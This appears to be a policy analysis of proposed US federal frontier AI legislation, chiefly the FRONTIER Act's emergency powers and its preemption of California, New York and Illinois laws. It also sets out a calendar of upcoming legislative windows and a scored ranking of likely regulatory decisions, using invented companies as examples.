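The largest addition would let the U.S. Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could bring up to ten years in prison. The July shutdown bill would give Homeland Security a similar power, but only over systems that a company already offers to others.

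The emergency power would also limit the president, because the government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. A future administration could not use export controls to deal with an imminent catastrophe, but it could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping a model's abilities from a rival state. The clause might therefore not have stopped this administration's June directive, which used export controls on two Anthropic models.

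### How much state law would it displace?

Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules on how people use AI and on government purchasing.

The word "new" could decide what happens to the existing laws. It could cover only duties created after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 standing, or any duty that goes beyond earlier law, including SB 53's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, since it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. But judges would give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text Congress enacts, and California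 could reasonably argue that a law in force since January 2026 is not new.

The ban on state rules would also protect developers of AI models of any size, while the federal duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Alder, the invented firm that trained its model with 3×10^25 operations, would have no duties under the act, and no state could give it any in these three areas. California's legislature found in 2025 that smaller developers might one day need rules, but the federal bill would stop the state from writing them in these areas.

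The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires thresholds that fit the developers who pose catastrophic risk, so an official could not lawfully raise them just to help a company. But if officials set them too high, the firms left out would have no federal duties and would still be exempt from state ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also worries that courts will apply the clause to ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The text gives some grounds for this. The transparency and auditing provisions mention catastrophic risk throughout, but the incident-reporting provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists the failure of a safety measure as an example. A developer could argue that that provision blocks a state from requiring reports when a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice.

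The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive, because the clause concerns what developers disclose, not how they treat staff. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of federal violations, so it would protect employees who reported a breach of the new act. However, the July bill dropped the June draft's federal protection against retaliation, so employees in states with weak laws would gain no new protection.

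The ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, before the federal rules were fully in place. Large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. The largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work.

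### An audit under a floor and under a ceiling

Illinois law requires Cedar, the invented company with $5 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, to have a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028. In this example, Cedar has spent $4 billion on AI over three years, which makes it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not a very large one, and Congress passes a federal law that takes effect on 1 March 2027.

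| Federal law | Who requires Cedar's audit? | Latest start | Could Illinois require more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Illinois | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act's duties as a floor | Illinois and the federal government | 1 January 2028 in Illinois; 1 March 2028 federally | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act as a ceiling | Federal government | 1 March 2028 | No |
| June 2026 draft | Federal government, through a licensed verifier | 1 March 2028 | Not until March 2030 |
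| 2025 moratorium | Nobody | None | Not while it lasted |

Under a floor, Cedar might have to prepare two reports, though one auditor could probably do most of the work for both. Illinois could later require auditors to test the model as well as check the company against its own framework, but a ceiling would prevent the state from adding that requirement.

Cedar's audit requirement would be at least as strict under the federal ceiling as it is in Illinois. It would start two months later, but the federal bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in Illinois. Cedar's framework would also have to meet federal minimum standards before the audit.

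The ceiling would leave larger gaps until the federal rules took effect. If courts read "new" broadly, California could not make Cedar follow its published framework after 1 March 2027, and no federal official could do so until March 2028. New York could no longer require incident reports, and the federal reporting system might not open until late August 2027. If Cedar's model escaped its control in May 2027, the company might have no legal duty to tell any American government unless someone's life was in immediate danger.

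The June draft's preemption would last three years. Preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it, so Illinois's audit duty would normally apply again once the three years ended.

### One national rule, or a floor?

Supporters of a single federal rule argue mainly that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive and confusing. Londono calls a patchwork of state rules "self-defeating," citing evidence from other digital technologies. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, gives the same reason for backing it. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules as early as March 2025.

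The three frontier laws are so far poor evidence of a patchwork. They share much of their text, and a company that meets the strictest rule on any point will usually satisfy the others. The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast. Illinois already requires an audit that the other two states do not, and a state that required changes to training itself would in effect set the rule for the whole country, because developers do not train a separate model for each state.

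A second argument for limiting state rules is that only the federal government has the expertise. It runs the classified tests, and Trahan's office said the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million. That is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to stop states from setting stricter rules. The center could test whether models help people make biological weapons while Illinois required audits.

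Supporters of preemption also argue that a bill without it cannot pass. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but said Congress needs "a bill like this that can actually pass". Companies have little reason to accept federal duties on top of state ones, and many Republicans want relief from state rules in return for new regulation. But preemption also loses votes. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote came when the same party controlled both chambers and the White House. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption in the June draft a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

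Supporters of a federal floor value the states' ability to act when Congress stalls. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, warned that the June draft would turn what is now a floor into a federal ceiling and keep states from dealing with new harms, according to Roll Call. CSIS describes the states as laboratories of democracy that are trying different approaches. The FRONTIER Act shows the benefit, since it takes its audits from Illinois and its deadline from New York, and a ceiling would end these experiments just as the first results came in.

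In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of the three state frontier AI laws described their laws as the strongest in the country "so far" and called on companies to coordinate on pacing AI development, which none of the laws requires. They did not discuss preemption in the published passage, but lawmakers who think their laws are no longer enough to address the danger are likely to want the freedom to pass stricter ones.

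Trahan answers the backstop argument with joint enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act, so the act could be enforced even if the federal government did nothing. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and ask the court for little.

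A new agency could also keep improving federal rules without waiting for a legislature. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework standards every year, and verifiers could change their methods as models changed. In *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this would let oversight evolve as fast as the technology. But these improvements would depend on one office, whose head the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, whereas now if one state loses interest, the other two states can continue.

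Some critics object more to the breadth of preemption than to preemption itself. In July Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, judged the June draft the best federal frontier safety proposal yet but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Within weeks he called the narrower FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the new version was meaningfully better but still had important problems. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they are evidence that some safety advocates became more supportive, but not that most did.

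The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a group that works on outside audits of AI and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Sponsors could easily make that change, which would close the gap in Cedar's case. Companies would have little reason to object, since they are already preparing to follow the state laws. An end date for preemption is harder to settle. The June draft had one, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged, but the July bill does not. Without an end date, states would remain barred until Congress let them act again, even if a later administration stopped licensing verifiers or let the framework standards go out of date.

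## Which coming dates could change the rules?

Every bill still pending in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse when the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Sponsors who still want them passed will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

Kingdon noticed that some policy windows open on a schedule, with a new legislative session, a statutory review, or an election. Others open without warning, as one did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Scheduled windows are short, so they favour proposals that somebody has already drafted. California legislators normally have to introduce their bills by late February, and New York's regular session ends in early June, so a group that starts drafting in January will probably miss both.

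People with a draft ready also have an advantage after an incident, but officials may have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law against two Anthropic models. SB 53 is a partial exception to the rule about scheduled windows because Wiener added its safety provisions halfway through the session, though he had SB 1047 to adapt.

### The calendar

Constitutions, statutes or the EU's AI Act set most of the dates below. The defence bill's timing follows custom, and Switzerland could still change the summit's date.

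| Date | What happens | Who decides | What could change | Text that is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the first Illinois duties start; California's definitions report is due | New York's AI office; California's legislature | Compute reporting, compute threshold | RAISE rulemaking clause |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress | Congress and the president | All three ideas | FRONTIER Act; AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
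| 4 January 2027 | California's legislature reconvenes and a new governor takes office | Legislature and governor | All three ideas | SB 1047; earlier drafts of SB 53 |
| 6 January 2027 | New York and Massachusetts sessions open | Legislatures and governors | Frameworks, whistleblower protection | RAISE's deleted whistleblower section; S. 2630 |
| 13 January 2027 | Illinois session opens | Legislature and governor | Frameworks and audits | SB 315 |
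| Spring to December 2027 | Annual defence bill | Congress and the president | All three ideas, and preemption | Any of the federal bills |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for older general-purpose models | Nobody, unless EU lawmakers delay it | Frameworks | In force already |
| 2027, day not confirmed | AI summit in Geneva | Governments and companies | Frameworks | Seoul commitments |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois frameworks and audits start; New York's first yearly report | State legislatures | Compute threshold, frameworks | Office's recommendations |
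| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | Voters, then a new president on 20 January 2029 | All three ideas | Executive Orders 14110 and 14409 |
| 1 January 2029 | California's auditor registry is due | State agency | Frameworks and audits | AB 1405 |
| No fixed date | EU compute threshold and Code of Practice | European Commission | Compute threshold, frameworks | AI Act's amendment power |

### New York's office can add duties without a new law

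From 1 January, under the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The office that administers the law has opened registration, and on 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

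The disclosure statement mostly covers ownership and contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, so Cedar, the invented company with $5 billion in annual revenue, would pay $365,000 if it didn't file for a year. The more useful result may be the list of filers that the office must publish, which would give the public an official record of who is covered. California does not provide one.

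The rulemaking clause in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is broader. It lets the office consider additional reporting or publication duties if they would help safety and transparency. The clause lists information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office as examples, but does not limit the office to these. The office could plausibly use it to make developers report how much compute they used in training, without a vote in the legislature. That would be the first mandatory compute reporting in the United States since Biden's order ended. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, and nobody has announced a plan to write one.

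The statute sets the 10^26 threshold, so the office cannot change it. Beginning on 1 January 2028, the office can use its yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders to recommend a change.

New York's legislature could also restore the whistleblower section it deleted from RAISE in June 2025, although it would again face the argument that general labour law already covers the issue. *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists California's whistleblower provisions among the main differences left between the two states' laws. Hochul told reporters in September that the state could also require a "kill switch".

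### California reviews its own definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. No available test meets all three criteria well. Outsiders can only estimate a developer's compute. Private companies rarely publish their revenue, and nobody knows the current year's revenue when a training run begins.

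The department must also follow federal definitions where they suit the act, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department's next report would have to deal with that bill's test of AI spending.

Two more reports start in 2027. The statute has them "beginning" on 1 January, not due by then, so they may arrive later in the year. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise safety incidents, and the attorney general will summarise reports from covered employees. A report with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because officials have already said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Legislators who agree could copy a wider definition from SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act.

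California has also begun to set up a system for outside audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do covered audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills.

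California is preparing auditors, but SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to have an audit. The preparation changes the argument over adding that requirement. In 2025 the Assembly committee wanted to wait until 2030 because the auditing industry was too young. Legislators could reuse the deleted clause.

Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on California's next governor, who takes office on 4 January and has yet to establish a record on the subject. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, could not run again.

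### Other states

Massachusetts legislators must refile S. 2630 once the new session opens. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says lawmakers there and in other states are asking how far they can go. She represents Massachusetts in Congress and wants AI legislation, so she is hardly neutral, but a fourth frontier law would fit the pattern of the past year.

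New governors matter for the same reason as in California. Democrats won several governorships in November, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) lists Georgia and Texas among them. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and the next one starts on 12 January 2027 and lasts 140 days. A frontier AI bill that fails in that session would normally have to wait until 2029.

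### What the new Congress could do

Democrats will control both chambers, so they will choose committee chairs, schedule hearings and hold subpoena power. Maria Cantwell, who has her own frontier AI framework, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the outgoing House's rules, committees submit oversight plans by 1 March of a Congress's first year, but the new majority could change that date when it adopts its own rules in January. The plans are not binding, but they will be an early sign of which committees intend to take up frontier AI.

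Trahan's updated bill is the closest to ready. She writes that it would give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest developers and make companies report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, whereas July's bill reserved its emergency power for imminent risks. Sponsors could also reintroduce Grassley's bipartisan whistleblower bill.

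The annual defence bill is the other route. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The armed services committees usually write their drafts in spring or early summer, and the final version normally becomes law in December. Trahan recalls that the White House tried and failed to put a ban on state AI laws into a defence bill after the moratorium failed. Supporters of preemption and of safety rules will probably both try to add measures to the bill in 2027.

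California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both let a state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so officials can adjust if Congress passes reporting rules without overriding state ones. A company could then comply with state law by following the federal rule, and breaking the federal rule would also break state law. RAISE also requires the company to send the state a copy of each report when it files with the federal government.

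### Will the president sign?

Hashim, writing in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer* the morning after the election, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption. One reason was that, on early counts, Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. He also thought that Trump, angry at losing, might change advisers, and that companies would soften their opposition because the next president might be a Democrat.

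Trump keeps his veto over any federal law, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and the 261 House members at the top of Hashim's range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Republican senators defied the White House in the 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium, but that was a vote to leave state laws alone. Voting to impose federal duties on companies over their own president's veto would be much harder.

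Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same veto. Since any bill has to get past an administration that prefers light regulation, he sees an opening for a light-touch law. He and the Cato Institute also want such a law, so he is recommending this outcome as well as forecasting it. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, is pessimistic for a different reason. She runs the research institute Data & Society and wants strong rules, but points out that both parties habitually give in to the technology industry's money and its warnings about the economy.

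In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on the legal site *Lawfare*, Smith and two co-authors (2026) expect that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A modest bill that preempts little state law would fit this prediction.

The main question is what Trump would accept, and his record supports the compromise view better than Hashim's. In March his administration asked Congress for preemption and no new regulator. In May he refused to sign an order on AI hours before the ceremony, then signed one with voluntary measures twelve days later. He can change position under pressure, but so far he has moved only to voluntary measures. It will be clear by about the middle of 2027 whether Hashim's forecast was right.

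### Europe's dates, and the ones it lacks

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. This deadline applies automatically unless EU lawmakers postpone it, as they did the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed those rules, took about eight months from proposal to law, so the Commission would need to propose a new delay by around the start of 2027. Many of the affected models will be old by the deadline, and some providers may withdraw them instead of documenting them.

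The Commission can change the compute threshold at any time by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An act adopted in January could apply by the summer. Each new model above 10^25 strengthens the case for raising the threshold.

The Act does not set a date for revising the Code of Practice either. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage reviews as appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge. By August 2027 the office will have had a year of enforcement, so that is a sensible time to check whether the exceptions for outside evaluators work. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must also evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

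Switzerland plans to host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. A summit can't bind anyone, but the 2024 Seoul summit set a deadline for companies to publish safety frameworks. The obvious candidate for Geneva is an updated Seoul pledge, perhaps with a body to check compliance, which the original lacked.

### The 2028 election

Americans elect a president on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Either party's winner could cancel the June 2026 order that day, and a Democrat could bring back compute reporting under the Defense Production Act, using the unfinished 2024 rule as a draft. A later president could revoke such an order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

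Trahan argues against waiting for the election, because the winner will have to work with whatever laws Congress has or hasn't passed by then. The schedule partly supports her argument, since Congress has less time for contested bills in an election year, which makes 2027 a better year than 2028 for passing legislation.

### Ranking the decisions

The table scores the windows on three criteria. Dates that need no fresh decision, such as the start of RAISE, are left out.

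- **Developers affected:** 1 for fewer than about ten, 2 for more than that, 3 for nearly every AI developer in the jurisdiction.
- **Hard to reverse:** 1 if a president or a company can undo the decision alone, 2 if a regulator or a state must go through a formal procedure, 3 if Congress has to pass another law.
- **Chance:** a rough judgement of how likely the decision is by the end of 2028, except for the new president's order, where it covers 2029.

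The score multiplies the three numbers. It measures how much could change, not whether the change would make anyone safer.

| Decision | Developers affected | Hard to reverse | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal frontier law, alone or in a defence bill | 3 | 3 | 40% | 3.6 |
| New EU compute threshold | 2 | 2 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Extra reporting rules in New York | 1 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Changes to California's SB 53 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 1.4 |
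| A fourth state frontier law | 1 | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Revised EU Code of Practice | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| New company pledges at a summit | 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.8 |
| A new president's order, in 2029 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The federal law gets 3 for developers because the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules would affect developers of any size, even though its duties would apply to only a few. Its chance is estimated at 40 per cent. Drafts are ready, there are Republican co-sponsors and companies are asking for national rules, but a bill would need 60 votes and could be vetoed, and the fight over preemption is unsettled. The EU threshold scores 2 because tens of models may soon be above the current threshold. The three state rows score 1 because they mostly bind the same few large companies.

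A reader who shares Hashim's optimism might put the federal law's chance at 75 per cent, which raises its score to 6.75. One who expects a veto might put it at 20 per cent, which lowers the score to 1.8, behind the European threshold but still ahead of every state decision. The federal law ranks first unless its chance is below about 27 per cent.

The scope of a federal law matters as much as its odds of passing. A light compromise that left state rules alone would affect only the large developers, so at the same 40 per cent probability it would score 1.2, the same as a fourth state law. The rows are also not independent, because a broad federal ceiling would block New York's extra reporting rules and much of what California might add. The New York and California windows are therefore most useful to people who act before Congress does.
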